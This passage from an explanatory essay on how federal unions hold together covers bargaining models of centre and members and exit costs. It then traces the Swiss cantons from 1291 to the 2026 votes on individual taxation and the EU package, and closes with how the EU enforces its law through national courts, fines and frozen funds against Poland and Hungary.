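| Moderate | 1.52 | $0.09 | 0.73 | $1.11 | $0.27 |
| Strong | 1.60 | $0.36 | 0.68 | $1.09 | $0.32 |
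| Very strong | 1.65 | $0.81 | 0.60 | $0.99 | $0.40 |

Members who write the rules choose a centre with moderate power. They increase its power until a little more would hurt them as much by weakening their bargaining position as it would help them by improving public goods.

If the centre writes the rules, it wants as much power as it can get without driving the members away. In the table it picks the strong centre, since members would refuse to join a very strong one. The members lose when the centre designs the union, but society as a whole need not, although De Figueiredo and Weingast conclude that it does. Here the members' gain and the centre's share add up to 41 cents per dollar under the strong centre and 38 under the moderate one. In practice the members may lose much more than in the table, because provinces that a central government creates can rarely refuse to join.

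Members may also disagree about how strong the centre should be. A state that would struggle to survive alone loses more by leaving, so the centre can return less to it and still keep it. Such a state wants a weaker centre than its stronger neighbours do. Under majority rule, the median member's preference prevails, and a state that expects the result to leave it worse off stays out. De Figueiredo and Weingast suggest that if all states contributed equally, small ones such as Rhode Island would subsidise the centre more than large ones such as New York.

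In the model, a centre has no reason to accept limits that it could avoid. De Figueiredo and Weingast suggest that China could pay for better public goods if it had a chamber like the American Senate, in which the provinces could block abuses. They think China's leaders had declined to create one because it would have reduced the centre's share and constrained the Communist Party.

Myerson (2019) argues that competition between leaders gives them a motive for self-restraint. A leader who wants power promises to reward supporters, but once in power would rather not keep those promises. Supporters who foresee this will not risk much for a leader whom nobody can judge. A leader who lets them form a court that can bring the leader down for breaking promises can recruit more of them and is more likely to win. This helps explain why some rulers accept checks, but it applies only when they have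 rivals. The court also protects the ruler's supporters, who may not be the union's members.

### Should leaving be cheap?

In the model so far, exit costs hurt members, which suggests that members should keep it easy to leave. *Valuing Exit Options* (Bednar 2006) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In Bednar's model, the governments of a union enforce the rules on one another mainly by retaliation. When compliance seems to have fallen, they all comply less for a while, as countries do in a trade war. Retaliation hurts all of them, and a member that can leave may do so rather than endure it.

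Suppose membership is worth 100 in normal times. At the start of a spell of retaliation it is worth 60 if the retaliation is severe enough to deter cheating well, and at most 75 if the members make it milder. The effect of an exit option then depends on its value:

- If independence is worth 50, nobody leaves, and the option has no effect.
- If it is worth 70, the members have to soften the retaliation to stop one another leaving. Softer retaliation deters less, so compliance falls and the union is worth less to all of them.
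- If it is worth 90, no retaliation is mild enough. The union breaks up at the first spell of trouble or never forms, although all its members would have been better off inside it in normal times.
- If it is worth 110, they leave and gain by it.

Having a mediocre alternative to the union therefore harms members. Bednar advises them to make leaving as unattractive as possible whenever a well-run union would be better than independence. De Figueiredo and Weingast miss this effect because their model fines a shirker in the same year as the offence, so leaving is no escape. But Bednar gives every government, including the central one, the same incentives, so the model has no centre with a special incentive to exploit members who have made it hard for themselves to leave.

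Leventoglu, Vanberg and Waggoner (2025), in *Federalism, political imbalance, and the right to secession*, consider a union in which one member dominates. Two states each produce 10 a year alone and 30 together. Each year one of them controls the federal government and proposes how to divide the 30. If the other refuses, each state gets only its own 10, less 2 lost to the deadlock. The state in control therefore offers 8 and keeps 22. If the weaker state is in control only one year in ten, it averages 9.4, which is less than it would have alone. Both states would gain from an even split, but the weaker state will not join because nothing would hold the stronger one to a promise to split evenly.

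If each state has the right to leave at a one-time loss of 1, the weaker state will no longer stay for 8. With δ at 0.75, the stronger state has to offer about 8.8 to keep it, which raises the weaker state's average to roughly 10.1. Both states then agree to the union, and neither ever secedes. But if the loss from leaving is too large, the threat to leave is not credible, and if the weaker state is in control less than about one year in thirteen, it will not join even with a right to leave. When power is fairly even, the right makes no difference because each state expects its turn in control.

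Leventoglu and colleagues count only four constitutions that explicitly allow secession: those of Croatia, Ethiopia, Liechtenstein, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. By contrast, 60 per cent of a sample of 142 international treaties let a party withdraw. One reason so few constitutions include the right may be that nobody expects a federation to honour it. Another is that many federations began when a dominant power granted some autonomy to regions it already ruled, so it did not need their consent.

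Burma and Ethiopia fit the argument well. Minority peoples in Burma insisted on a right to secede before they would accept the constitution of 1947, and minority peoples in Ethiopia did the same in the early 1990s. The clauses helped to win agreement, but they may not have restrained the dominant group afterwards. Burma's constitution ended in a military coup in 1962, before any state had used the right.

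How easy it should be to leave a union thus depends on whether shirking or exploitation is the greater danger. Making exit hard suits a union of fairly equal members that mostly need to stop one another shirking. Where a strong centre or a dominant member could exploit the rest, the weaker members need a way out, and a promise of one does little to protect them unless they could actually use it.

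### What the model leaves out

De Figueiredo and Weingast analyse the centre's dealings with each member separately, so their model leaves out alliances between the centre and some members against another. Suppose the centre withholds the 75 cents it owes one of its thirteen members, gives 5 cents to each of seven others and keeps 40. In the model, the cheated member would leave and take its future payments with it, making the scheme unprofitable. But if the seven favoured members help to keep that member in the union, the centre can repeat the scheme every year. A centre can also bargain with members one at a time. De Figueiredo and Weingast note that Russia's government did this with its regions in the 1990s.

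Experiments suggest that victims of such schemes often fail to get help, and that communication improves their chances. In Cason and Mui (2015), *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, a leader decided whether to take money from one participant and share it with another. The two could resist together, but the one who received a share had a reason not to. Successful joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 per cent when participants could send free-form messages instead of more restricted ones. An earlier experiment, *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, found that leaders were less likely to abuse their position when the others could tell each other whether they meant to resist, even though these messages were not binding.

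Cason and Mui repeated the game with groups making every decision, which is closer to the situation of member states. Leaders tried to divide their subordinates as often as before, and the subordinates resisted as often. These results support the idea that members need a shared understanding of what to resist. But the idea has limits, since resistance still failed in two cases out of five when people could talk freely. A real member may also gain far more from siding with the centre than a laboratory participant gains from siding with the leader.

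The model also simplifies by assuming that nobody mistakes an innocent state for a shirker. The centre misses some offenders, but if it fines an innocent state, every member can see that the fine is wrongful. Bednar (1997), in *Federalisms*, assumes instead that governments see only how well the union is doing overall, so they cannot tell whether a poor result comes from cheating or bad luck. If bad luck looked like cheating one year in twenty, a union with a grim trigger, under which members never forgive, would last only twenty years on average.

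In Bednar's model, members instead set a threshold for results. If results fall below it, they all stop cooperating for a fixed period, even if nobody cheated, and then start again. Small lapses barely affect the results, so members get away with them, and no finite penalty brings cheating down to zero. In the 2006 version, doubling the range of random error doubles the amount of cheating, while doubling the penalty halves it. Bednar's wider theory adds courts, voters and parties as milder safeguards that can punish a single offender.

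The model also holds relative power constant. Members choose the centre's strength once, and θ, δ and exit costs never change afterwards. In a real union, trade, a common currency and shared debts can make leaving more expensive over time. The states in the earlier example might join when leaving is free and they receive $1.13 for each dollar. If the exit cost later rises to 50 cents, they will receive at most 98 cents and still stay, even though nobody has amended the constitution. A member whose power grows, by contrast, can threaten to leave more credibly and demand better terms. Fixed terms would be hardest to maintain among members that could copy themselves or grow very fast.

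Finally, members in the model can always leave at a cost, which is the same for each member whether one leaves or all do. In practice, a powerful centre might defeat them. The formulas indicate roughly what would follow. With δ at 0.75, once leaving costs a member $4, or four years' payments, the centre can't credibly promise to return anything. Even if the members all agree that it has broken the constitution, their joint threat to leave no longer deters it.

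The centre's reason to keep the rules depends largely on whether it would profit from a fight. De Figueiredo and Weingast point out that if secession led to a stalemated civil war, the centre would collect nothing from the departing members. The most it could credibly promise would then go back up to 75 cents on the dollar, however much the war harmed the members. In this model, members that keep enough force to deny the centre a victory can hold it to a better bargain without ever using that force.

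## How did the Swiss cantons stay united without a strong centre?

Until 1798 the Swiss cantons kept nearly all the money and armed force in their union, so the centre was too weak to exploit them or to punish a canton for shirking. They stayed together for centuries, then fell to a French army within weeks. Modern Switzerland dates from 1848, when a new constitution gave the centre its own revenue but placed unusually tight limits on it.

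Switzerland has had at least five political orders since 1291, one of them a unitary state, though people often say that a single confederation has lasted since then. In August 1291 three mountain communities, Uri, Schwyz and Nidwalden, promised one another help against attack, rejected judges from outside their valleys and agreed to settle quarrels by arbitration. Their pact created no institutions, and its text refers to an older pact that it renewed. Few people knew of the document before the eighteenth century. The federal government adopted 1291 as the founding date for an anniversary in 1891, when it hoped to reconcile the Catholic cantons that had lost a civil war in 1847.

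| Years | Order | Common institutions | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 1798 | Pacts among as many as thirteen cantons | A diet of instructed envoys | French invasion |
| 1798–1803 | Helvetic Republic, a unitary state | A national parliament and a five-member executive | Coups and revolt; Napoleon restored the cantons |
| 1803–1813 | Confederation under Napoleon's Act of Mediation | A diet and a chief magistrate | Napoleon's defeat |
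| 1815–1848 | Confederation of 22 cantons | A diet and an army of cantonal contingents | Civil war and a new constitution |
| Since 1848 | Federation | A parliament, an executive and courts | Still in force, after full revisions in 1874 and 1999 |

### The old Confederacy

By 1353 eight cantons belonged to the Confederacy, but they had no common treaty. Bern had a pact only with Uri, Schwyz and Unterwalden, so Zurich could get Bernese help only by going through those three. The terms also differed. Zurich could make other alliances freely, while Glarus needed its partners' consent. Under the Zurich pact of 1351, a canton that came under attack decided on oath whether it needed help, and the others had to send troops at their own expense.

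The pacts also set out how to arbitrate disputes. If Zurich quarrelled with its partners, each side named two arbitrators, who met at the abbey of Einsiedeln and chose a fifth if they were divided. Basel, Schaffhausen and Appenzell, which joined between 1501 and 1513, had to stay neutral when other cantons fought and try to mediate.

Arbitration worked best when the parties were already tired of fighting. In the 1440s Zurich fought Schwyz and its allies over the lands of a count who had died, and allied with Austria, the Confederacy's old enemy. In 1450 an umpire from Bern ruled that this alliance conflicted with Zurich's older pact with the Confederacy, and Zurich gave it up. But by then, after years of war, Zurich knew it could not win.

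The only common institution was the Diet, a meeting of envoys at which each canton had one vote. The envoys carried instructions from their governments. If a proposal went beyond these, they took it home *ad referendum*, for their governments to decide. The modern word "referendum" comes from this practice. A majority could generally bind the rest only in running the territories the cantons owned together. The Diet had no treasury, no standing army and hardly any officials.

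The territories that the cantons ruled jointly did much to hold the union together. In 1415 the cantons conquered the Aargau from the Habsburgs, Austria's ruling family, and kept the part around the town of Baden as a shared possession. They later added Thurgau in the north-east and several Italian-speaking valleys in the south. The cantons that shared a territory took turns appointing its governor, usually for two years, and divided the fees and fines. Their envoys met every year to check the governors' accounts, so the cantons had to deal with one another even when relations were bad.

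A canton that left the Confederacy stood to lose its share of the joint territories. It would also have left its rivals in control of land on its borders. The American states had no comparable reason to stay on good terms with Congress.

The cantonal governments' shared interest in controlling their subjects also did much to hold the Confederacy together. In an agreement at Stans in 1481, they promised to help one another against rebellion. When peasants in Bern, Lucerne, Solothurn and Basel rose together in 1653, Protestant and Catholic governments joined to crush them. The people of the joint territories had no vote in the Diet.

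### Religious war and collapse

In the 1520s Zurich, Bern, Basel and Schaffhausen became Protestant, while most of the other cantons stayed Catholic. Zurich and five Catholic cantons went to war in 1531, and the peace let each canton choose its religion. Catholic and Protestant cantons fought again in 1656 and 1712, partly because both sides wanted to control worship in the joint territories. After winning in 1712, Zurich and Bern forced the Catholic cantons to give up their share in ruling Baden and part of the land around it.

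None of these wars ended with a canton leaving the union or annexing another. Appenzell settled its religious quarrel by dividing peacefully into two half-cantons in 1597. But the union could no longer reform itself. The Catholic cantons formed their own league in 1586, and each side held its own diets. In 1655 Zurich and Bern proposed a single pact for all thirteen cantons. The Catholic cantons refused, and within months the two sides were at war. Schwyz withdrew in the 1670s from a 1647 agreement on quotas for a common defence force, and other Catholic cantons followed.

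In January 1798, with French troops on the border, the Diet's envoys swore to uphold the old pacts and went home within a week. Vaud, a French-speaking territory under Bernese rule, had just declared its independence and welcomed the French. Other cantons sent Bern some soldiers, most of whom did not fight. Bern surrendered on 5 March, and the French carried off its large treasury.

France was also defeating much bigger states with central armies in those years, so a stronger Diet might not have saved the Confederacy. Its fall still exposed two weaknesses: its members did not fight for one another when France invaded, and many of their subjects saw no reason to defend it.

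### Between two constitutions

The French replaced the Confederacy with the Helvetic Republic, which reduced the cantons to administrative districts. The Republic went through four coups in under five years, and a revolt broke out as soon as French troops withdrew in 1802. This is some evidence that the Swiss would not accept central rule, although a government that came with an occupying army would have been unpopular under any constitution.

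The Federal Treaty of 1815 was firmer than the medieval pacts. All 22 cantons signed the same text. Each had to supply two soldiers for every hundred inhabitants, and a small duty on imports funded a common war chest. But the treaty had no amendment procedure, and an attempt to replace it failed in 1833. Change came only after the Sonderbund War of 1847, in which the Diet's majority defeated a separate league of seven Catholic cantons.

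The winners drafted a constitution in about two months. The cantons accepted it by fifteen and a half votes to six and a half, with each half-canton counting as half a vote. Lucerne reached a majority in favour by counting people who didn't vote as supporters. The Diet then declared the constitution in force in all cantons, including those that had rejected it. An American state that rejected the Constitution of 1787 could at least stay out of the new union for a time, as Rhode Island did until 1790.

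### The federation of 1848

The drafters copied the American pattern of two chambers. The National Council represents the people, and the Council of States has two seats for each canton and one for each half-canton. Every law must pass both chambers in identical form. Members vote without instructions, so a cantonal government can no longer stop business by failing to instruct its envoys.

The drafters gave executive power to a Federal Council of seven equal members rather than to a single president. The two chambers jointly elect the council for four years and cannot dismiss it during that term. One member serves as president for a year, mainly to chair meetings. Sharing power makes it harder for one leader to turn the centre against the cantons, and leaves room to include minorities. But the winners of the 1847 civil war were slow to share power, and the first Catholic conservative did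 not join the council until 1891.

The constitution also transferred customs duties to the central government and let it abolish tolls between cantons. The cantons received compensation of four batzen (a small coin) per inhabitant, or more if their lost tolls had been worth more. This compensation helped the drafters avoid the kind of resistance New York had put up to a federal import duty. Customs then supplied most federal revenue until the First World War.

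At first the centre took few other powers. The army consisted mainly of cantonal contingents, and the constitution forbade the centre to keep standing troops. Voters and cantons rejected a more centralizing constitution in 1872 and accepted a milder one in 1874. The 1999 constitution, still in force, mostly restated existing law in modern language. The centre has gained many powers since 1848, but each new power has required a constitutional amendment.

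The cantons still carry out most federal law. For example, their tax offices assess and collect the federal income tax, and the cantons keep 21.2 per cent of it. Unlike under a requisition, federal law fixes what each taxpayer owes, and the federal tax authority can appeal to a court if a canton assesses too little tax. A canton that collected less would also lose part of its own share.

Courts can correct a canton without force. Appenzell Innerrhoden refused women the vote in cantonal affairs until 1990. That November the Federal Supreme Court ruled that this violated the federal constitution, and women took part in the canton's next open-air assembly in April 1991.

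### Taxes that expire and laws that courts must apply

The Swiss constitution limits federal taxation more tightly than most. The federal income tax may take at most 11.5 per cent of a person's income, and the constitution also sets the highest rates of value-added tax (VAT). Raising these limits requires an amendment, which must win a double majority. The federal government's power to levy either tax also expires at the end of 2035 unless voters and cantons renew it.

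The income tax has the time limits because the centre introduced it as an emergency measure in the two world wars and kept it afterwards without ever getting permanent authority. In 1950 voters rejected a plan to replace it with contributions from the cantons, which would have revived something like requisitions. In 1970 a majority of voters backed a revision of federal taxes, but 13 of the 22 cantons opposed it. The government proposed a changed version the next year, and every canton accepted it.

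Voters last renewed both taxes in 2018, with 84 per cent in favour. A refusal would now cost the centre well over half its revenue and force drastic cuts in pensions, the army and payments to the cantons. Few voters could want that, so the threat to let the taxes lapse is not very credible. But the expiry date gives opponents a regular chance to bargain over the terms, and the fixed rates prevent the centre from raising more without voters' approval.

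However, the courts have unusually little power to check the centre, because Article 190 of the constitution requires them to apply federal statutes, even unconstitutional ones. A canton that believes a new federal law takes away its powers therefore cannot have the law struck down, although the same courts can annul the canton's own laws. Defenders of the rule think the last word should belong to voters, who can challenge any new federal law in a referendum, rather than to judges. Parliament considered full constitutional review in 2011 and 2012 but rejected it.

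The Swiss Federal Council's *Legal aspects of the Switzerland–EU package (Bilaterals III)* (2026) explains that the Federal Supreme Court in principle puts international law above federal statutes, with some exceptions that do not apply to human rights. A Swiss judge may therefore refuse to apply a federal statute that violates a human-rights treaty, but must apply one that violates only the Swiss constitution.

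Taxes on married couples show the practical effect. Switzerland taxed spouses on their combined income, so two earners could pay a higher rate after marrying. In 1984 the Federal Supreme Court found that Zurich's tax law treated couples unfairly, and the cantons had to adjust their taxes. The federal income tax had the same defect, but no court could set it aside. Parliament did not pass a full remedy until 2025, and some cantons then tried to stop it.

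### When eight cantons call a vote

Since 1874 any eight cantons have been able to force a national referendum on a federal law. They must request it within 100 days of the law's publication. Citizens can also force a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures in the same period. A simple majority of voters then decides.

The cantons did not use this right for almost 130 years. In 2003 Parliament passed a package of tax cuts for families, homeowners and share dealing that would also have reduced cantonal revenue, and eleven cantons called a referendum. According to Swissvotes' *Steuerpaket*, a page in a database of Swiss votes, parties representing 62.4 per cent of the electorate supported the package, but eleven of their cantonal branches departed from the party line. In May 2004, 34.1 per cent of voters approved the package, and it lost in every canton.

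The second cantonal referendum concerned a 2025 law meant to remedy the marriage penalty, under which each spouse will file a separate tax return. Swissinfo (2026) reports that ten cantons and several conservative parties challenged it. The law applies to cantonal and municipal taxes as well as federal ones, so every canton has to rewrite its tax rules. According to *Individualbesteuerung*, by the voter-education project easyvote, opponents argued that the cantons had already dealt with the marriage penalty and that the law intruded on cantonal powers.

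The cantons lost this time, as the law passed on 8 March 2026 with 54.3 per cent of the vote. Le News' *Swiss voters reject plan to cut broadcasting fee and back individual taxation* (2026) shows a wide regional divide, from 69 per cent in favour in Vaud to 68 per cent against in Appenzell Innerrhoden. Cantons worth 13 of the 23 cantonal votes rejected the law, according to Wikipedia's *2026 Swiss referendums*. The polling firm gfs.bern's *Zusammenfassung der VOX* (2026) found that equality was the main motive for voting yes. The cantons must put the law into effect by 2032.

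Neither case proves that the cantonal referendum is powerful. Other opponents also called for a referendum each time, and in 2003 they handed in 57,658 signatures, enough to force a vote without the cantons. In the vote itself, the cantons' objections prevail only if a majority of voters agree. The right may matter more as a threat while Parliament is drafting a law, but that influence is hard to measure. Even so, eight cantons can call a referendum far more cheaply than a committee that has to collect signatures, and cantonal finance ministers who campaign against a tax cut can warn voters about its local costs.

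### Double majorities

A constitutional amendment must pass the harder test of a double majority, of voters and of cantons. A canton's voters decide its vote, whatever its government thinks. The twenty full cantons have one vote each and the six half-cantons have half a vote each, for a total of 23, so an amendment needs at least 12. A voter in Appenzell Innerrhoden has about forty times as much weight in the cantonal count as one in Zurich.

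By the end of 2020 the cantons had blocked ten constitutional amendments that a majority of voters supported, eight of them since 1970. The most recent would have made Swiss companies liable for some harms they cause abroad. That proposal had little to do with cantonal powers, which suggests that requiring a majority of cantons to approve amendments protects the political preferences of small rural cantons as much as their autonomy.

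| Vote | Test | Voters in favour | Cantonal votes in favour (of 23) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax package, 2004 | Simple majority | 34.1% | 0 | Rejected |
| Corporate liability, 2020 | Double majority | 50.7% | 8.5 | Rejected |
| Electronic identity, 2025 | Simple majority | 50.4% | 7.5 | Accepted |
| Individual taxation, 2026 | Simple majority | 54.3% | 10 | Accepted |

The law on electronic identity would have failed by a wide margin if it had needed a double majority. Le News' *Swiss voters back digital IDs and homeowner tax reform* (2025) explains that the cantonal count did not matter because the law changed only a statute.

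Voters and cantons can also disagree when two amendments are on the ballot. If citizens propose an amendment and Parliament offers an alternative, voters may approve both and say which they prefer. Suppose 52 per cent of voters prefer the citizens' version but 60 per cent of the cantonal votes favour Parliament's. Under the rule in the Swiss federal government's *Cash initiative and counter-proposal*, officials add each version's percentage of voters to its percentage of cantonal votes. The citizens' version scores 52 plus 40, or 92, and Parliament's scores 48 plus 60, or 108, so Parliament's takes effect. A large lead among the cantons can therefore outweigh a small lead among voters.

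### The dispute over the EU agreements

The choice between the two tests is now central to a dispute over Switzerland's relations with the European Union. Switzerland is not a member but takes part in much of the EU's single market through separate agreements. A new package, Bilaterals III, would commit Switzerland to adopt changes in EU law in the fields the agreements cover. The Swiss could still refuse a change, but the EU could respond with proportionate countermeasures if arbitrators found a breach.

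The constitution requires a double majority for joining a "supranational community" or an organisation for collective security. The package does neither, so the Federal Council wants an optional referendum, which needs only a simple majority of voters. But under the previous constitution, Parliament put three treaties to a double majority although no clause required it. One of them, on joining the European Economic Area, failed in 1992 with 49.7 per cent of voters in favour but only 7 of the 23 cantonal votes. The Federal Council accepts that such a vote is still possible if a treaty seriously affects the country's internal structure, but says the new package does not.

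Supporters of a double majority think the duty to follow EU law would change Swiss institutions enough to justify one. Some want to write approval of the agreements into the constitution, which would make a double majority compulsory. In *‘Constitutional amendment concerning Bilaterals III’ parliamentary initiative* (2026), the Federal Council objects that this has never been done and would set a precedent for later treaties. It also points out that 15 of the 26 cantonal governments it consulted favoured an optional referendum, which would not give their voters the veto that a double majority would.

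Both sides know that the choice of test may decide the outcome. The foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, admitted that the Federal Council's choice was partly tactical, since the package might fail a double majority (Le News' *Swiss government favours simple majority vote on EU deal* (2025)). The law on individual taxation, for example, led by more than eight points among voters but was still two cantonal votes short of a double majority.

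The chambers had not settled the matter by late November 2026. The Council of States had backed a double majority, both in the legislation and in a separate constitutional amendment, according to Le News' *Switzerland’s upper house puts its stamp on the EU deal* (2026). In the National Council, one committee voted 14 to 11 for a mandatory referendum and another 15 to 10 for an optional one. Le News' *Swiss parliament split over how to put EU deals to a vote* (2026) reports that the full chamber set aside six days for the debate in a session from 30 November to 18 December.

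The Swiss constitution states tax rates as numbers, which is the kind of clear line De Figueiredo and Weingast had in mind. It is much vaguer about treaties that fall short of membership. Parliament decides which majority such a treaty needs, and no court can review that decision, so politicians who want a particular result on Europe also choose the majority required for it.

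## How does the European Union get its law obeyed without an army?

The EU leaves most enforcement of its law to its members' own courts. The European Commission, an executive in Brussels, proposes laws and checks whether members follow them. Ministers from the 27 governments, meeting as the Council, pass most laws together with an elected Parliament. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg decides what the laws mean. None of these bodies has an army or the power to arrest a minister.

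### One rule, from a vote to a pay packet

In 1993 the Council adopted the Working Time Directive, which entitles workers to at least four weeks' paid leave a year. Britain's government disliked the directive and abstained, but could not block it because it needed only a qualified majority. Since 2014 a qualified majority has meant 55 per cent of the members (now 15 of 27) with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. It takes at least four governments to block a law on population alone, so Germany, France and Italy cannot do it by themselves.

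A directive sets a result and leaves each member state to achieve it through national law by a deadline. A regulation, such as the EU's law on AI, applies as it stands. Britain asked the Court of Justice to annul the Working Time Directive, lost on nearly every point in 1996, and put the rules into national law in 1998.

A British Gas salesman named Lock earned about 60 per cent of his income from commission. When he took leave at Christmas in 2011, he received his basic pay and commission on earlier sales. But he made no sales while away, so he earned less in the following months. He sued his employer in an employment tribunal in Leicester.

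British rules on holiday pay seemed to leave out commission, so the tribunal asked the Court of Justice whether the directive allowed that. Any national court may send such a question, and a court of last resort generally must. The Court answered in May 2014 that holiday pay has to reflect commission, since workers who lose money by taking leave may decide not to take it. The case then went back to the tribunal in Leicester, which in 2015 interpreted the British regulations to include commission. The Court of Appeal upheld that decision the next year.

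Under the Articles of Confederation, a state legislature could defeat a requisition by doing nothing. In Lock's case, by contrast, enforcement required no further action from the British government after 1998. A salesman brought the complaint, British judges gave the order, and British Gas faced the usual penalties for disobeying a British court.

### Direct effect and primacy

The Court of Justice built this system in the 1960s on two doctrines that the founding treaties did not spell out. In 1960 Van Gend en Loos, a Dutch transport company, imported a chemical from West Germany and had to pay a duty of 8 per cent, up from 3 per cent before the Netherlands reclassified the chemical. The treaty forbade members to raise duties on one another's goods, but the Dutch, Belgian and German governments argued that a private company could not rely on the treaty in a national court. The Court ruled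 in 1963 that the company could. Under this doctrine of direct effect, individuals can use a treaty provision in court if it is clear, unconditional and needs no further government action.

In *Costa v ENEL* (1964), the Court of Justice held that the treaty prevails over any conflicting national law, whatever its date. Lawyers call this rule primacy. Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer, had refused to pay an electricity bill of 1,925 lire because he thought Italy had broken the treaty by nationalising the power companies. Italy's Constitutional Court had just held that a later Italian statute prevailed over the treaty. The Court of Justice reasoned that the treaty would then bind each member only for as long as its parliament liked. In 1978 the Court of Justice added that every national judge, however junior, must set aside a conflicting national law without waiting for the legislature or a higher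 court.

Directives have a weaker form of direct effect. Once the deadline for putting one into national law has passed, people can rely on its clear provisions against the state but not against a private firm. That is why the Leicester tribunal had to reinterpret the British regulations instead of applying the directive. Since 1991 people have also been able to claim damages from a government whose failure to implement a directive has cost them money.

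Direct effect and primacy offer a way around Hamilton's objection that only an army could punish a state. A government that ignores EU law can lose a case in its own courts, and it must then either comply or defy its own judges. Many judges have welcomed this arrangement, perhaps partly because it lets even a junior judge overrule a minister with the support of the EU's Court of Justice.

National constitutional courts accept the primacy of EU law only with reservations. In May 2020 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers in approving bond purchases by the European Central Bank. The Commission opened proceedings against Germany and dropped them in 2021 after the German government promised to respect primacy. A government that can choose or punish judges is a greater danger to the system, since it may be able to prevent litigants from relying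 on EU law at all.

### Acting against a government

When a member breaks EU law, the Commission can begin an infringement procedure. It sends a formal notice, the two sides argue in an administrative stage, and the case goes to the Court of Justice if they do not settle (Lyall, 2018). Another member may also sue. A member that loses must comply without delay, according to *Asylum policy* (2024), a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU on a Hungarian case. If the member still does not comply, the Commission can go back to the Court under Article 260 and ask for a fine, as a lump sum, a daily penalty or both.

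The Court cannot seize a government's property, but the Commission pays every member money for farming, poorer regions, research and other purposes, and it subtracts any fine that a government refuses to pay. Congress could not do this in the 1780s because it owed the states little that it could withhold. Deducting fines works best on countries that receive a lot of EU money.

In 2020 the EU adopted a regulation that lets the Council suspend payments when failings in a member state's courts or administration put the EU budget at risk. Hungary and Poland held up the EU's long-term budget for weeks to resist it. They later asked the Court of Justice to annul it and lost in 2022.

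Article 7 of the EU treaty provides the most severe penalty. If the heads of government unanimously find that a member has seriously and persistently violated the EU's basic values, the Council can suspend some of that member's rights, including its vote. The accused member has no vote on the finding, but any other member can block it by voting against it.

| Measure | Who must agree | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
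| Infringement case | Commission and Court | A binding judgment |
| Case under Article 260 | Commission and Court | Lump sum, daily penalty or both |
| Conditionality regulation, 2020 | Commission and a qualified majority in the Council | Suspended payments |
| Article 7 | All other heads of government, then a qualified majority in the Council | Loss of rights, including the vote |

### Poland and its judges

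After 2015 a nationalist government in Poland set out to control the courts. In 2018 it lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges, which would have removed about a third of them at once. That October the Court of Justice ordered the government to stop, and by the end of the year Poland had reinstated the judges without being fined.

Poland was more stubborn about a new chamber that could discipline judges for their rulings, including for sending questions to Luxembourg. In October 2021, after Poland ignored an order to suspend the chamber, the Court fined it €1 million a day. The Court halved the rate in 2023 (Telex, *European Court of Justice imposes €200 million fine on Hungary*, 2024). The fine totaled more than €500 million when it ended that June, and the Commission recovered the money by deduction. Poland had abolished the chamber in 2022, mainly to obtain some €35 billion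 from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, but the chamber's replacement did not fully satisfy the Court.

The Commission also started the Article 7 procedure against Poland in December 2017. Hungary promised to veto any penalty, and the heads of government never voted on one. Polish voters removed the government in October 2023. In early 2024 the Commission gave Poland access to as much as €137 billion based on the new government's reform plans, and it closed the Article 7 case in May. Poland's president, an ally of the old government, then blocked many of the reforms.

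### Hungary's fines and frozen funds

In December 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that Hungary was unlawfully denying people the chance to apply for asylum. After an earlier ruling that May, Hungary had closed the border camps where it detained applicants, but it changed little else. The Commission asked the Court to fine Hungary, proposing a little over €16,000 a day, according to Telex. On 13 June 2024 the Court imposed €1 million a day and a lump sum of €200 million. It reasoned that Hungary was deliberately evading a whole common policy and shifting the cost to other members.

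Viktor Orbán, then prime minister, refused to pay the fine. ABC News reported that the Commission began to deduct the €200 million from Hungary's EU payments that September. Zsiros (2026), in *Hungary's Magyar demands migration fine refund from EU*, puts the total fine at almost €1 billion by July 2026. At the same daily rate, it would have passed €1.1 billion by December.

In De Figueiredo and Weingast's terms, Hungary's fine was certain but too small to deter. The daily penalty added up to €365 million a year, less than 0.2 per cent of the country's national output, and keeping asylum seekers out was popular.

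The EU withheld much larger sums from Hungary over corruption and the independence of the courts. In December 2022 the Council suspended about €6.3 billion under the 2020 regulation, and the Commission held back other regional funds and some €10 billion in recovery money under separate rules. Hungary changed its court laws the next year. Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023) covers the release that followed in December. The release came just before a summit at which Hungary could have vetoed membership talks with Ukraine, and Orbán left the room while the other leaders agreed to open the talks. The Commission attributed the release to the court reforms, but the European Parliament sued it over the decision. Whatever the Commission's motive, a member could evidently hope to trade its veto for frozen money.

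On 12 April 2026 Hungarians voted Orbán out after 16 years. Péter Magyar's party won 141 of 199 seats, enough to amend the constitution. *Hungary* (Wahl, 2026), a chronology of the year's legal changes, records that by mid-July the country had agreed to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes fraud against the EU budget in national courts, and had passed a constitutional amendment to undo much of Orbán's system. *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the government amended more than 100 pieces of legislation. In October the Council lifted its suspension and released €4.2 billion. Hungary had already lost about €2 billion of the original sum by missing deadlines in 2024 and 2025.

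It is hard to tell how much the freeze contributed to Orbán's defeat. Magyar campaigned on it, and Fortune (2025) reported that at the start of 2025 he promised to "bring home the billions". Euromaidan Press' *The €35 billion Hungary lost while Orbán picked fights with Brussels* cites an estimate by the Hungarian research institute GKI that EU funds had added 1.4 percentage points a year to growth, two-thirds of Hungary's total growth. But Hungarians also had the EU's highest inflation over the preceding decade and many corruption scandals to be angry about. A freeze can also help a government by letting it blame Brussels for hard times, as Orbán tried to do.

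Even a friendly government may refuse some of the EU's demands, as the asylum fine shows. Magyar's cabinet incurred another €69 million in fines in its first ten weeks. Magyar called the fine unfair because other members were adopting similar border policies, and he wanted the money back. In early December, Euronews' *Hungary hopeful of deal to lift EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines* (2026) described an agreement as close, but the Commission still insisted on full compliance with the Court's rulings.

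In both countries the biggest changes came after voters had replaced the government. EU penalties made defiance expensive and gave the opposition something to promise, but they rarely made a determined government abandon a policy it cared about. Poland's retreat in 2018 is the main exception. Relying on elections also tempts the Commission to reward a new government before it has carried out its promised reforms. In Wahl's chronology, the law professors John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele warn that the Commission unfroze Poland's money too soon and should pay Hungary only once its new laws are working in practice.

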